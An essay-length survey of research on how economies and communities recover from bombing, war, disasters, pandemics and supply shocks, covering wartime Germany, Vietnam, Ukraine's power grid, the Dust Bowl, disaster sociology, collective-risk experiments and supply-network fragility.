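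American commanders might have bombed poor districts more heavily than rich ones, or the reverse. Miguel and Roland therefore used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the border between North and South Vietnam. Foreign powers agreed on that line in 1954, and some of the heaviest bombing later took place near it. A district's distance from the line predicts how many bombs fell on it, but should otherwise have little to do with its prospects. This assumption is open to some doubt because ground fighting was also heavy near the border.

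By 2002, the bombing had no clear remaining effect on local poverty, consumption, electricity supply, literacy or population density. Heavily bombed districts still consumed somewhat less in the early 1990s but then caught up. Extra government investment in these districts in the early 1980s probably helped.

Like the Japanese study, this one compares places within a country, so it cannot measure the war's effect on Vietnam as a whole. Miguel and Roland note that average income in 2005 was $3,256 in Vietnam and $8,666 in Thailand, though they call any inference from that gap speculative.

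The damage seems to have lasted in neighbouring Laos, which American aircraft also bombed heavily. JPRI's *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) links the bombing to slower growth and a slower shift to a modern economy. Unexploded bombs are a likely reason, since they make it dangerous to plough or build for decades. Vietnam has many too, but perhaps its government was better able to direct money to the damaged areas.

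### German arms production under bombing

German industry had to adapt during the bombing, whereas the cities in these studies rebuilt after it had stopped. For a long time industry succeeded. The official index of arms output, set at 100 for early 1942, reached 322 in July 1944, then fell to 263 in December and 227 in January 1945.

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) uses captured records and the questioning of German officials to explain how Germany could increase arms output even as bombs destroyed some of its factories. It concludes that Germany had entered the air war with a lot of slack to draw on. Much of its industry worked only one shift a day, many machines stood idle, and shops and homes were well stocked.

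The bombing of Germany's ball-bearing plants shows how industry adjusted. Plants around Schweinfurt made about half of the country's bearings, which nearly every engine and vehicle needed. After a raid in August 1943, output there fell to 35% of its earlier level, and a second raid followed in October. Managers drew on stocks, redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing and moved production to scattered sites. Many machine tools had survived under the collapsed roofs. Production returned to its earlier level by the autumn of 1944, and the investigators found no measurable effect on essential war production.

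In *War of attrition*, Harrison and Voth (2025) think the rise in output was real but less impressive than it looked. The index made Albert Speer, the armaments minister, look more successful than he was because it did not show declining quality or the contribution of occupied Europe. Germany also drew on the labour of conquered peoples, and by 1944 foreigners made up a fifth of its civilian workforce in industry, transport and farming.

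German civilians also bore much of the burden. Harrison and Voth describe a post-war British comparison of 21 heavily bombed towns with 14 largely spared ones. Total output in the bombed towns fell 13.7% behind that of the spared towns, but arms output fell only 6% behind, because officials shifted the losses to civilian goods. In Bavarian towns, the yearly death rate rose from 122 to 191 per 10,000 in 1944.

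Two later campaigns did much more damage. One targeted the synthetic oil plants, which were too large and complex to scatter. At Leuna, the biggest, several thousand workers restarted production within about ten days of the first raid in May 1944. The cycle of bombing and repair continued through 22 attacks, and the plant averaged 9% of its capacity over the whole period.

The other campaign, against railways and canals, finally brought down overall arms production. Weekly freight loadings fell from about 900,000 wagons in August 1944 to 214,000 in early March 1945. Most German industry ran on coal, and moving factories to scattered sites had protected them from bombs but made them more vulnerable to transport disruption. The Bombing Survey dates the sharp fall in production to December 1944. Harrison and Voth report that rail shipments collapsed only in the districts that bombers attacked,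 and that arms output fell one or two months later.

They divide the air war into three phases, with these quarterly averages:

| Phase | Bombs on economic targets | Of which on transport | Arms output lost, in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| To early 1943 | 7,000 tons | 1,000 tons | None |
| From spring 1943 | 81,000 tons | 27,000 tons | 16 |
| From about mid-1944 | 285,000 tons | 113,000 tons | 123 |

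Between the second and third phases, bombing increased about three and a half times and losses almost eight times. Harrison and Voth call their division into phases a conjecture, and Germany was also losing battles and territory by then. But the pattern fits the idea that buffers can hide the damage a growing shock causes until they run out.

### Repairing Ukraine's power grid

Ukraine has similarly had to repair its electricity system under repeated attack since October 2022, when Russia began large-scale strikes on it. The World Bank, the Ukrainian government, the European Commission and the UN publish a joint assessment of war damage each year. The February 2025 edition reported that damaged or destroyed energy assets had increased by about 70% in a year, and the February 2026 edition reported a further rise of about 21%. The damage therefore roughly doubled in two years, despite constant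 repairs.

In January 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine needed 18 gigawatts of electricity and could generate only 11. Kyiv's experience that month resembled Leuna's. A strike on 9 January cut off heating to about 6,000 apartment buildings, according to the city's mayor, and crews reconnected most of them within days. Another strike on 20 January cut off heating to about 5,600 buildings, nearly 80% of which had only just got it back.

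Besides making repairs, Ukraine's grid operators ration power through scheduled cuts, and businesses run their own generators. In 2025 DTEK, the country's largest private energy company, opened 200 megawatts of batteries. They are spread across six sites, which makes them harder to knock out than one power station. Their combined output is only about 1% of the demand Zelensky described, but they can help steady the grid after a strike.

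Much of Ukraine's replacement equipment and some of its electricity come from abroad. Ukraine joined the continental European grid three weeks after the 2022 invasion and can now import more than 2 gigawatts. Lithuania dismantled an idle power plant, and the European Union helped ship about 2,400 tonnes of the plant's equipment to Ukraine in 149 consignments.

Ukraine's economy shrank by about 29% in 2022 and then grew each year through 2025, but it was still roughly a fifth smaller than in 2021. These figures show that a state can keep functioning under sustained attack. They can't be used to measure how much each adaptation contributed, because there is no similar country that escaped attack to compare Ukraine with.

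### Damage that lasted

The American Dust Bowl of the 1930s destroyed topsoil that people could not rebuild. Drought and intensive ploughing left the soil of the Great Plains bare, and by the 1940s wind and water had stripped many areas of more than three-quarters of their topsoil. Hornbeck (2012), in *The Enduring Impact of the American Dust Bowl*, compared badly eroded counties with less eroded ones in the same state that had been similar before 1930. Between 1930 and 1940, the value of farmland fell by 30% more in the badly eroded counties than in the less eroded ones.

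Land prices reflect what buyers expect land to earn in future. If buyers had expected farmers to adapt soon, prices should have fallen much less than current revenue. Hornbeck compared the fall in land prices with the fall in revenue, and also tracked revenue over time. Both methods suggest that changes in farming recovered less than a quarter of the initial loss.

Government advisers told farmers to turn cropland into pasture and to grow hay instead of wheat, but few did so before the 1950s. Among badly eroded counties, those with more banks in 1928 converted cropland to pasture sooner, which suggests that some farmers elsewhere could not borrow the money to do so. Banks were also failing across the country during the Great Depression.

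Most of the adjustment came from people leaving or choosing not to move in. Relative to low-erosion counties, the population of high-erosion counties was 12% lower by 1940 and about 23% lower by 1960. The land never fully recovered, but many of the people who had depended on it found work elsewhere. In *Dust Bowl Migrants* (2023), Hornbeck tracked the people themselves and found only modest effects on their average wages in 1939.

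National economies can also suffer lasting losses. *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth* (Hsiang and Jina, 2014) reconstructed every country's exposure to about 6,700 tropical cyclones between 1950 and 2008. The timing and strength of storms vary by chance from year to year, so Hsiang and Jina could compare each country's growth before and after a strike. They found that a cyclone stronger than 90% of the others reduced income per person by 7.4% two decades later, a loss equal to 3.7 years of average growth.

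The loss builds up slowly. A country that grows by 2% a year would go from 100 to 149 in 20 years. With a 7.4% loss from the cyclone, it would still reach about 138, so its people would be much richer than before and might never notice the loss.

By contrast, Cavallo, Galiani and colleagues found in *Catastrophic Natural Disasters and Economic Growth* (2013) that only the very deadliest disasters had a lasting economic effect. They compared each country that suffered a large disaster with a weighted average of other countries that had followed the same path beforehand. Ten years after the deadliest disasters, average income in the affected countries was 10% lower than when the disaster struck, whereas the comparison countries suggest that it would otherwise have been 18% higher.

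Two of the cases explained this result. An earthquake destroyed much of Managua, the capital of Nicaragua, in 1972, and another struck Iran in 1978. Revolutions overthrew both governments in 1979. Once Cavallo and colleagues allowed for these revolutions, they found no significant lasting effect even from the worst disasters.

However, this adjustment may remove part of the disasters' effect. The Nicaraguan dictator's circle stole much of the earthquake relief, which helped turn the country against him. If the earthquake contributed to the revolution, some of the revolution's economic damage should count as an effect of the earthquake. That argument is much weaker for Iran, where the revolution was already under way when the earthquake struck.

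These results conflict less than they seem to. Cavallo and colleagues studied very deadly disasters, which are rare, so they could easily have missed a loss of 7%. Hsiang and Jina could detect a loss that size because they had data on thousands of storms. Davis and Weinstein measured population shares, and a city can regain its share while the whole country stays poorer than it would have been. Recovery also depends on what the shock destroyed. People can replace a house within a few years if they still have skills, savings and a working government, but topsoil and public order are harder to restore.

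### The influenza of 1918

Most of these shocks struck some places and spared others, but influenza reached nearly every country in 1918 and 1919. Few unharmed places were left to send help or to serve as a comparison. The pandemic killed people without damaging buildings, and many of the dead were young adults.

*The Coronavirus and the Great Influenza Pandemic* (Barro, Ursúa and Weng, 2020) provides the best international estimate of the pandemic's economic damage. It compares more than 40 countries with different death rates and accounts separately for deaths in the First World War. It estimates that influenza killed about 2% of the world's population and that, at this death rate, it reduced output per person by 6% and consumption by 8% in the typical country.

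That estimate is uncertain because the war disrupted most of these economies at the same time and many countries kept poor records of deaths. In the United States, where about 0.5% of people died, the same ratio implies a loss of only 1.5%. This fits the short, mild recession that the economist François Velde found in weekly and monthly American data.

The 1918 influenza pandemic, like the Black Death, left survivors with more land and equipment each, though the increase in 1918 was slight. Output per person nevertheless fell, at least at first. The Black Death killed a much larger share of the population, but England's real wages also fell after it before they rose, so a short-term loss does not rule out a later gain.

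### Outside help

The bombed cities recovered within countries that had survived the war. Japan still had hundreds of undamaged towns and a countryside that could send people and food, and after the war it received American aid and could trade again. Money set aside to rebuild particular cities contributed little. Davis and Weinstein attribute less than one percentage point of growth in the worst-hit cities to it, but they did not count national food aid or support for industry, which went to damaged and undamaged places alike.

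Vietnam's government could move investment between regions, people from the Dust Bowl could look for work in California, and Ukraine can import transformers and electricity. None of these cases can show how quickly a city would recover if every other city were in the same condition. Germany in early 1945 came closest, because its railways had collapsed and its regions could not supply one another. German production did not recover until the fighting had ended and outsiders could help, and much of the country's industrial equipment was still usable then. In 1945 West Germany had 20% more industrial buildings and machinery, by value, than in 1936.

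## Field studies and experiments on behaviour under threat

Until outside help arrives, the people at the scene have to rescue and feed one another. Since the late 1940s, sociologists have studied how these people behave, mostly by going to disaster sites. More recently, economists and biologists have tested in laboratories whether groups will pay to avert a shared loss. The field researchers mostly found people helping one another, often at some risk to themselves, but the laboratory groups often failed to prevent losses even when they could easily have afforded to.

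### Panic and mutual aid

*Metaphors Matter* (Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski, 2006) traces the field research to the early Cold War, when American government agencies wanted to know whether the public would panic after a nuclear attack. The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli co-founded the best-known programme, the Disaster Research Center, in 1963. Its teams arrive soon after a disaster, watch what people do, interview residents and officials, and collect logs, maps and memos before anyone throws them away.

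People often say they panicked when they mean they were frightened. Many disaster researchers reserve the word for flight in which people abandon even their strongest obligations, as when parents leave young children behind. Quarantelli (2001) concludes in *The Sociology of Panic* that such flight is very rare. He told the sociologist Lee Clarke that he could point to only "a very few marginal instances" in nearly 700 field studies (Clarke 2002, *Panic*).

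One of Clarke's cases is the 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky, which killed 165 people. About 1,200 people were in a room with three exits, one of which led towards the fire. Most queued calmly at the other two. When smoke and flames came in, some screamed, pushed or climbed over tables, but they did not attack weaker people to get ahead of them. Clarke thinks more people would have lived if they had felt the urgency sooner.

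Reports of panic can be false. In the 1970s a Swedish radio station broadcast a fictional news programme about an accident at a nuclear plant, and within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic. Quarantelli describes a survey that found that fewer than 10% of listeners had believed the programme, fewer than 1% had reacted in any way, and nobody had fled.

People do sometimes panic. According to *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, this usually happens when escape routes seem to be closing fast, flight seems to be the only way to survive, and no one is there to help. People who are completely trapped, as in a sunken submarine, tend not to panic.

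This evidence has gaps. Quarantelli notes in *Some Legal and Criminal Implications of Research Findings* (1988) that most of the field studies took place in the United States. Clarke concedes that nobody has surveyed all disasters, so there are no statistics on how rare panic is. Interviews reach only survivors, who may not volunteer that they pushed past someone. Still, if panic were common, researchers would probably have found more of it across hundreds of studies of very different events.

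Strangers, too, helped one another after the London bombings of 7 July 2005, which struck three underground trains and a bus and killed 52 people. Drury (2025) recalls in *20 years since the London bombings* that survivors on the trains were alone for more than 15 minutes before rescuers reached them. In the dozens of accounts that Drury and colleagues gathered, passengers shared water, tied tourniquets, worked together to remove train doors and filed out in an orderly way. Many described a feeling of unity with the strangers around them.

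Drury argues that a shared threat gives people a shared identity, which makes them more willing to help and better able to coordinate. The accounts fit this explanation, but they cannot show whether the shared identity led people to help one another or resulted from their having done so.

### Hurricane Katrina and "elite panic"

Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80% of New Orleans at the end of August 2005. Tierney and colleagues studied how three newspapers covered the storm and the two weeks after it. The media reported murders and child rapes in the Superdome, a stadium where thousands had taken shelter, but these reports turned out to be groundless. Another study of the coverage, *Disaster mythology*, found that reports of looting were mainly repeated second-hand accounts.

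Officials acted on such reports. Within three days of the storm, the governor and the mayor had ordered police to pursue lawbreakers instead of concentrating on rescue, while people were still trapped in flooded houses. Military police searched hundreds of evacuees for weapons and drugs as if they were criminal suspects. On 4 September, police responding to a report that officers were under fire shot six unarmed people on the Danziger Bridge, killing two. Tierney and colleagues argue that diverting police from rescue reduced stranded people's chances of survival, though they do not estimate how many died as a result. They add that after many disasters, fear of looters keeps residents in dangerous homes.

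In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) call this kind of failure by people in authority "elite panic". They describe three forms, in which leaders fear public panic, cause it, or panic themselves. Clarke's earlier article gives an example of the first. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the operating company played down the danger, even to government officials, to prevent panic. Clarke and Chess call their argument "evocative, not definitive". It rests on examples, so it cannot show how often leaders react this way.

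Some looting took place in New Orleans after Katrina, but its scale is unknown. Frailing and Harper (2010) used burglary as a stand-in for looting and found higher rates around Katrina than around the hurricanes that hit the city in 1947 and 1965. The rate was already higher in the month before Katrina, so part of the difference reflects ordinary crime. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tales of looting and crime are often exaggerated after natural disasters* (2017) reports that after Hurricane Harvey struck Houston in 2017, prosecutors in a county of nearly five million people charged about 63 people with storm-related crimes in just under a week. Many thefts never lead to a charge, but the number is very small for a county of that size.

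### When people loot or turn on one another

New York lost power on the evening of 13 July 1977. Before power returned the next day, people had looted shops and set fires, and police had made more than 3,700 arrests. Van Brown (2026), in *Forecasting Crime During Disaster*, argues that the blackout gave an already angry population an opportunity. The city had come close to bankruptcy, jobs were disappearing, and the poverty rate rose from 14.5% in 1969 to 20.2% in 1979.

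But poverty alone can't explain the looting. Poverty was still high in the 1990s, yet New York saw no widespread looting in the 2003 blackout. Van Brown also chose to study New York in 1977 and New Orleans in 2005 because crime had occurred in both, so the comparison can't show how often a deprived city stays calm.

In 1989, Hurricane Hugo destroyed most buildings on the Caribbean island of St Croix and left the government almost unable to function. Looting was widespread there but did not break out in other places the storm hit hard. According to Quarantelli, whose explanation Tierney and colleagues summarise, residents did not expect the authorities to help and had no idea when anyone else would, and the island already had a lot of crime and sharp resentments over class and race. St Croix may be a better guide to a very large catastrophe than London is, because far more people would be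 waiting for help that might not come.

Looting and mutual aid can occur in the same city at the same time. After a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck central Chile on 27 February 2010, crowds in Concepción emptied supermarkets, and some people took televisions as well as food. Residents who had heard rumours of approaching gangs barricaded their streets and stood guard at night. The government sent in troops and imposed a curfew. Neighbours also shared food and water. Drury and other psychologists later surveyed 1,240 people affected by the earthquake and found that those who felt more united with other survivors had given more help.

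Field researchers can easily miss violence that happens inside homes. Van Brown cites research showing that requests for restraining orders in Santa Cruz, California, rose by 50% after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake.

Industrial contamination seems especially likely to divide a community. Clarke (2003), in *Conceptualizing Responses to Extreme Events*, discusses sociologists' distinction between "altruistic" communities, which pull together after a disaster, and "corrosive" ones, whose members turn on each other. In the Japanese city of Minamata, mercury from a chemical factory poisoned people who ate local fish. Many residents depended on the factory for work, and some shunned the victims who demanded compensation. In the fishing town of Cordova, Alaska, the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill led to resentment of those who made money from the clean-up and to a lawsuit that lasted until 2008.

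Contamination may divide people because it lacks some of the conditions that usually unite them after disasters. Van Brown lists several that Quarantelli and his colleague Russell Dynes proposed, including an outside threat that everyone can identify and agreement on what to do first. After contamination, the culprit may be the town's main employer, the poison may be invisible, and residents may disagree about who has been harmed. There is also no clear moment when the danger ends.

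### The Iberian blackout of 2025

Almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power shortly after midday on 28 April 2025. Trains stopped, traffic lights went dark, and card payments and many mobile networks failed. Bystanders directed traffic, strangers gathered around battery-powered radios, and villagers took food and water to passengers on stranded trains. Shoppers bought up water, batteries and candles, which was reasonable for each household but left less for people who came later. There was no widespread looting. Several people died, including three members of a family in Galicia poisoned by generator fumes.

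The public stayed calm, which fits the usual finding, but the blackout was a mild test because the weather was good and operators had restored nearly all of the supply by the next morning. Still, a quick return of power does not guarantee calm. New York's blackout of 1977 was about as short, and there was widespread looting.

### Cooperation after disasters and wars

The political scientist Daniel Aldrich has studied whether social ties also help in the years after a disaster. In *Building Resilience* (2012) he compared neighbourhoods and villages hit by the Tokyo earthquake of 1923, the Kobe earthquake of 1995, the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 and Hurricane Katrina. He measured social ties using indicators such as voter turnout and the number of local associations. Places with stronger ties generally recovered better, even after he allowed for damage and wealth.

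Aldrich suggests that neighbours who know one another share information and supplies, work together to press the authorities for help, and are more willing to return because they expect others to. Takeda and Yamagishi's account of Hiroshima's recovery also depends on such expectations. But social ties are hard to measure, and voter turnout may partly reflect other advantages, such as stable employment or a responsive local government.

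Strong ties can also harm outsiders. In New Orleans, well-organised neighbourhoods were better at keeping out trailer parks for people who had lost their homes. In southern India, some village councils left widows, Muslims and members of the lowest castes off the lists for tsunami aid.

Researchers have found a similar pattern after wars. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of nearly 20 studies, which drew on evidence from more than 40 countries. Most of the studies compared people who had suffered more wartime violence with people who had suffered less, often years after the fighting. Those who had suffered more took part in more local groups and community activities, and tended to be more generous in experiments with money. The average effect was modest, but it appeared in very different wars.

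This cooperation mostly seems not to extend beyond a person's own group, though this is less certain because fewer studies tested it. In experiments in Georgia and Sierra Leone, for example, people who had experienced more violence when young shared more equally with members of their own group, but not with outsiders. War may therefore strengthen communities without making peace between them more likely.

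Part of the effect could come from who stays. A study of communities in Nepal suggested that less cooperative people were more likely to flee during the civil war, which would leave a more cooperative community even if nobody's behaviour had changed. Bauer and colleagues considered such explanations but doubted that they account for the whole pattern.

### Paying to avert a shared loss

In a disaster, people respond to harm they can see. Milinski and colleagues (2008) designed an experiment, the *collective-risk game*, to test whether people will also pay to prevent a loss that has not yet happened. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated part of it, sets out the rules:

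- Six players each receive €40.
- In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a joint fund.
- If the fund reaches €120, everyone keeps the money they have left.
- If it falls short, they all risk losing what they have left, with a probability that they know in advance.

The fair share is €20 each, which leaves every player with €20 for certain. Ten groups played at each level of risk:

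| Chance of losing savings if the group fails | Sure amount left after paying a fair share | Expected amount left if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The failures at 10% are easy to explain, because players did better on average by keeping their money and taking the risk. At 50%, paying and keeping the money had the same average outcome, though a cautious player should still have preferred the sure €20. The failure of half the groups at 90% is more troubling, because paying was clearly worthwhile for the group.

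The groups that failed at the 90% risk level missed the target only narrowly, which is the most expensive way to fail. If three players put in €20 each and the other three €18 each, the fund holds €114, and the players have a 90% chance of losing the €20 or €22 each has left. Each player kept paying while hoping that others would make up the difference.

The results depend on how the game is set up. In the version reported in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, players started with between €20 and €60, and the poorer ones carried a disproportionate share of the effort. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected, although this did not change the behaviour of those determined to pay nothing.

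### When nobody knows how much is enough

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players, unlike Milinski's, do not know exactly how much they have to raise. They divided 400 German students into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip in the group's pool paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the pool fell short of a threshold, everyone lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

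When players knew the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. All ten groups reached it when players knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. In another version, players bought their chips before a spinning wheel set the threshold anywhere from 100 to 200. These groups bought only 77 chips on average. Nine of the ten were certain to fall short, and the tenth, which had a 93% chance of falling short, also did.

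A single player's incentives explain the difference. With a known threshold of 150, suppose the other nine players buy 15 chips each. If the tenth player also buys 15, the chips cost €6 and the pool pays back €7.50, a gain of €1.50. If the tenth player buys none, the pool pays back €6.75, but the player loses €15 because the group misses the threshold, for a net loss of €8.25. Every player's contribution is essential, so no one gains by buying fewer than 15 chips if the others each buy 15.

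With an unknown threshold, no single contribution is clearly essential. Each chip beyond 100 lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the €0.05 return, the chip is worth €0.20 to its buyer but €2 to the group as a whole. A player acting selfishly would therefore never pay €1 for it, although the group would gain if everyone did. The table shows one player's average gain or loss:

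| Chips that each of the other nine buys | Player buys none | Player buys 10 | Player buys 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +€6.00 | +€7.00 | −€1.00 |
| 10 | −€10.50 | −€11.00 | −€19.00 |
| 0 | −€15.00 | −€15.50 | −€25.00 |

If all the others buy 20 chips, the player does best by buying only the ten cheap ones. If everyone does this, the pool holds just 100 chips and disaster is certain. Even the cheap chips then lose money, because each costs €0.10 and returns €0.05. Selfish players therefore end up buying no chips and losing €15 each, although they would each lose only €1 if all bought 20.

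The students' cooperation did not break down that far. About a third bought no chips, but slightly more students bought exactly ten, which suggests that many were willing to help while it was cheap. Their promises were much less reliable than when the threshold was known. On average, they pledged nearly 16 chips each but bought fewer than eight.

Cooperation also depends on how uncertain the threshold is. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would succeed when uncertainty is small and fail once it passes a certain point, and their later experiments strongly supported this. With the prices and losses above, that point comes when the range of possible thresholds is about 16 chips wide. Within a narrower range, each chip reduces the risk enough to be worth €1 to its buyer. *Threshold uncertainty,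 early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), which reviews such experiments, reports that people contribute more when they know that a danger point exists, even if they are uncertain where it is.

### Helping afterwards and paying beforehand

The students in these games faced a different kind of problem from the passengers in London, and were probably no more selfish. A passenger who ties a tourniquet can see who needs it and may save a life even if nobody else helps. In the collective-risk game, a player who pays €20 achieves nothing if the others pay too little, and can't see anyone the money has helped. Helping after a disaster also requires less agreement, because the most urgent tasks are often obvious.

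When New Orleans flooded during Hurricane Katrina, volunteers rescued neighbours and strangers in private boats. Scientists and engineers had warned for years that a strong hurricane could flood the city, but no one knew when it would come or how much protection would be enough, and governments left the levees too weak. Despite these rescues, more than a thousand people died in Louisiana.

The games probably exaggerate how hard prevention is within a country, because the players had no way to make one another pay. A government can raise taxes to build levees and require builders to make houses that withstand earthquakes. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that treaties can also change the incentives. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, did so by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. Without such penalties, governments dealing with one another are more like the students,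 since no higher authority can make them contribute.

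## Supply networks under shock, from 2011 to the Hormuz closure of 2026

Like a levee, a second supplier or a larger stock of parts costs a firm money every year but helps only in a crisis. Some of the benefit also goes to other firms that would otherwise have had to stop work. Economists have modelled how supply networks could fail, and several large shocks since 2011 have let them measure how real networks behave.

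### How reliable firms can form a fragile network

*Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2020) studies goods that need customised parts. Rolls-Royce, for example, designed an engine for the Airbus A380 because Airbus could not buy one off the shelf. In the paper's model, every product needs *m* different inputs, and a firm has *n* possible suppliers for each. A link between a firm and a supplier works with probability *x*, and might fail because of a strike, a factory fire or a late delivery. The firm can produce only if, for every input, it has at least one working link to a supplier that can itself produce.

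Let *r* be the share of firms that can produce. Any one supplier then delivers with probability *xr*, and all the suppliers of an input fail with probability (1 − *xr*)<sup>*n*</sup>. In a long supply chain, firms and their suppliers are in the same position, so *r* must satisfy

*r* = [1 − (1 − *xr*)<sup>*n*</sup>]<sup>*m*</sup>

Suppose each product needs five inputs and has four possible suppliers for each. If links work 70% of the time, *r* is about 0.93. If they work 65% of the time, the only solution is zero, and nobody at the end of a long chain can produce anything. The reason becomes clear if one follows the chain stage by stage, starting from firms that need no customised parts:

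| Stages of customised production | Share of firms that can produce, *x* = 0.70 | Share of firms that can produce, *x* = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| 12 | 0.93 | 0.00 |

After one stage the two networks look almost equally safe. When *x* is 0.70, the losses shrink from stage to stage and soon stop. When *x* is 0.65, suppliers become less reliable at each stage, so the losses accelerate until no firm can produce. As *x* falls past about 0.678, the share of firms that can still produce drops from 82% to zero. A manager who checked only the firm's own suppliers would have little warning of this collapse.

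The jump depends on products needing several inputs. With a single input and four suppliers, 98% of firms could produce even at 0.65. The jump also depends on the number of suppliers per input. With five inputs, increasing the suppliers for each from four to five would raise the share of firms able to produce at 0.65 from zero to 96%.

Elliott and his co-authors then let firms decide how much to spend on strengthening their links. A planner acting for the whole economy would never stop close to the threshold, because a little more spending there brings an enormous gain. Firms acting for themselves can end up exactly at the threshold under a wide range of costs and profits, because each bears the full cost of a stronger link but shares the benefit with its customers. The network then copes well with scattered failures, but a small shock that weakens every link at once, such as a credit squeeze,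 can bring it down.

The calculation assumes that the links fail independently. On that assumption, four suppliers that each fail 30% of the time will all fail at once less than 1% of the time. But if all four ship through the same strait, the extra suppliers give no protection against its closure.

### What the model leaves out

These equations don't include time. In them, a firm without a working supplier produces nothing, whereas a real factory can run on its stocks for a while. A factory with 30 days of parts loses no output if its supplier takes 20 days to repair a machine, and loses 10 days of output if the repair takes 40. Real firms can also redesign a product or pay more for a part from a new supplier, and suppliers have a strong reason to get back to work quickly.

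The model also deals with customised parts, whereas oil, wheat and urea are much the same whoever sells them. A buyer who loses one supplier of these goods can usually outbid someone else for another supplier's cargo. Shortages therefore tend to spread through higher prices, and the people who can't pay go without.

The threshold is therefore best read as a warning about what can happen when stocks have run out and parts have no substitutes. How often real networks come close to it has to be measured.

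### Japan's earthquake of 2011

The earthquake and tsunami that struck northeast Japan on 11 March 2011 killed almost 20,000 people and caused the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output, and their growth rate fell by 2.2 percentage points. On its own, that would have lowered national growth by about 0.1 percentage points, but it fell by more than four times as much.

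Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, obtained a credit agency's records of who bought from whom, covering about half of all firms in Japan. They compared firms with links to the disaster area with firms further away in the network. Over the next year, sales growth was lower by:

- 3.8 percentage points for firms with a supplier in the disaster area
- 3.1 points for firms with a customer there
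- 2.8 points for the customers of those firms' customers, two links from the disaster
- 2.1 points for suppliers' suppliers

In a model fitted to these results, the total loss is 0.47 percentage points of national growth. Without trade between firms inside and outside the area, it would have been 0.21 points, so more than half of the damage came through supply links. Other economists attribute the loss to the lasting fall in Japan's electricity output after the accident, but a national power shortage would have hit linked and unlinked firms alike, so it can't easily explain the differences between them.

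The effect of the 2011 disaster in Japan shrank with distance from it, whereas in the model of Elliott and his co-authors the effect of a shock can grow with distance. Japanese industry was far from the model's threshold.

The 2011 earthquake in Japan stopped a factory at Naka that made microcontrollers for much of the world's car industry. Its customers could not quickly switch to other chips, so carmakers and other firms sent as many as 2,500 people a day to help rebuild the factory, and production restarted in less than three months.

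Firms found it harder to replace suppliers in the first weeks. Carvalho and his co-authors note that American subsidiaries of Japanese companies produced much less in the months after the earthquake because they depended on parts from Japan. Over a full year, firms seem to have found some alternatives.

The economists Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat (2016) found a similar pattern in the United States, where they tracked large companies whose suppliers had been hit by storms, floods and other disasters. A customer's sales growth typically fell by two to three percentage points, a large drop given that the affected supplier was one of many. The losses were concentrated among customers that bought inputs few other firms could make. Those customers' other suppliers, which no disaster had hit, also lost sales, because a customer that lacks one part stops ordering the rest.

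An earthquake could do more damage if it struck a manufacturing centre such as Japan's Tokai region, where one is expected. Carvalho and colleagues used their model to estimate a chance of more than 50% that an earthquake there would reduce growth by about half a percentage point within 30 years, and a chance of more than 10% that the loss would be up to 2.17 points. Even the larger loss would be a bad recession rather than a collapse, though the model assumes that the rest of the country keeps working.

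### Europe without Russian gas

In 2021 Russia supplied more than half of Germany's natural gas. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Germans argued about whether their economy could survive without Russian gas. The head of the chemical company BASF warned that a sudden cutoff could destroy the economy, and some economists expected losses of up to 12% of output. *What if?*, a 2022 paper by Rüdiger Bachmann and eight other economists, estimated a loss of 0.5% to 3%.

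Most of the disagreement was about substitution. Economists measure it with an *elasticity*, which is zero if firms can't replace any gas with other inputs and rises as replacement gets easier. In a standard formula, if gas makes up a share *s* of costs and its supply falls to a fraction *g* of the earlier level, output falls to

[*s* × *g*<sup>−*k*</sup> + 1 − *s*]<sup>−1/*k*</sup>

of what it was, where *k* is (1 − elasticity) / elasticity. With a share of 1% and a cut of 30%, the losses are:

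| Elasticity | Loss of output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 0.05 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.8% |

A very small ability to substitute makes the difference between ruin and an ordinary recession. Engineers who knew a particular furnace could correctly say that it needed gas, but Bachmann and his co-authors pointed out that the country could close that furnace and import what it made.

Russia cut deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany in steps from June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. In *The Power of Substitution* (2023), Benjamin Moll, Moritz Schularick and Georg Zachmann, economists from the optimistic side of the debate, reported that German gas consumption fell by about 20%, with industry using 26% less and households 17% less. Norway and other countries sent more gas, and Germany opened a terminal for liquefied gas in December 2022. Chemical companies shut some ammonia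 plants and bought ammonia abroad. Output fell sharply in the industries that used the most gas, but the economy as a whole had only a mild recession.

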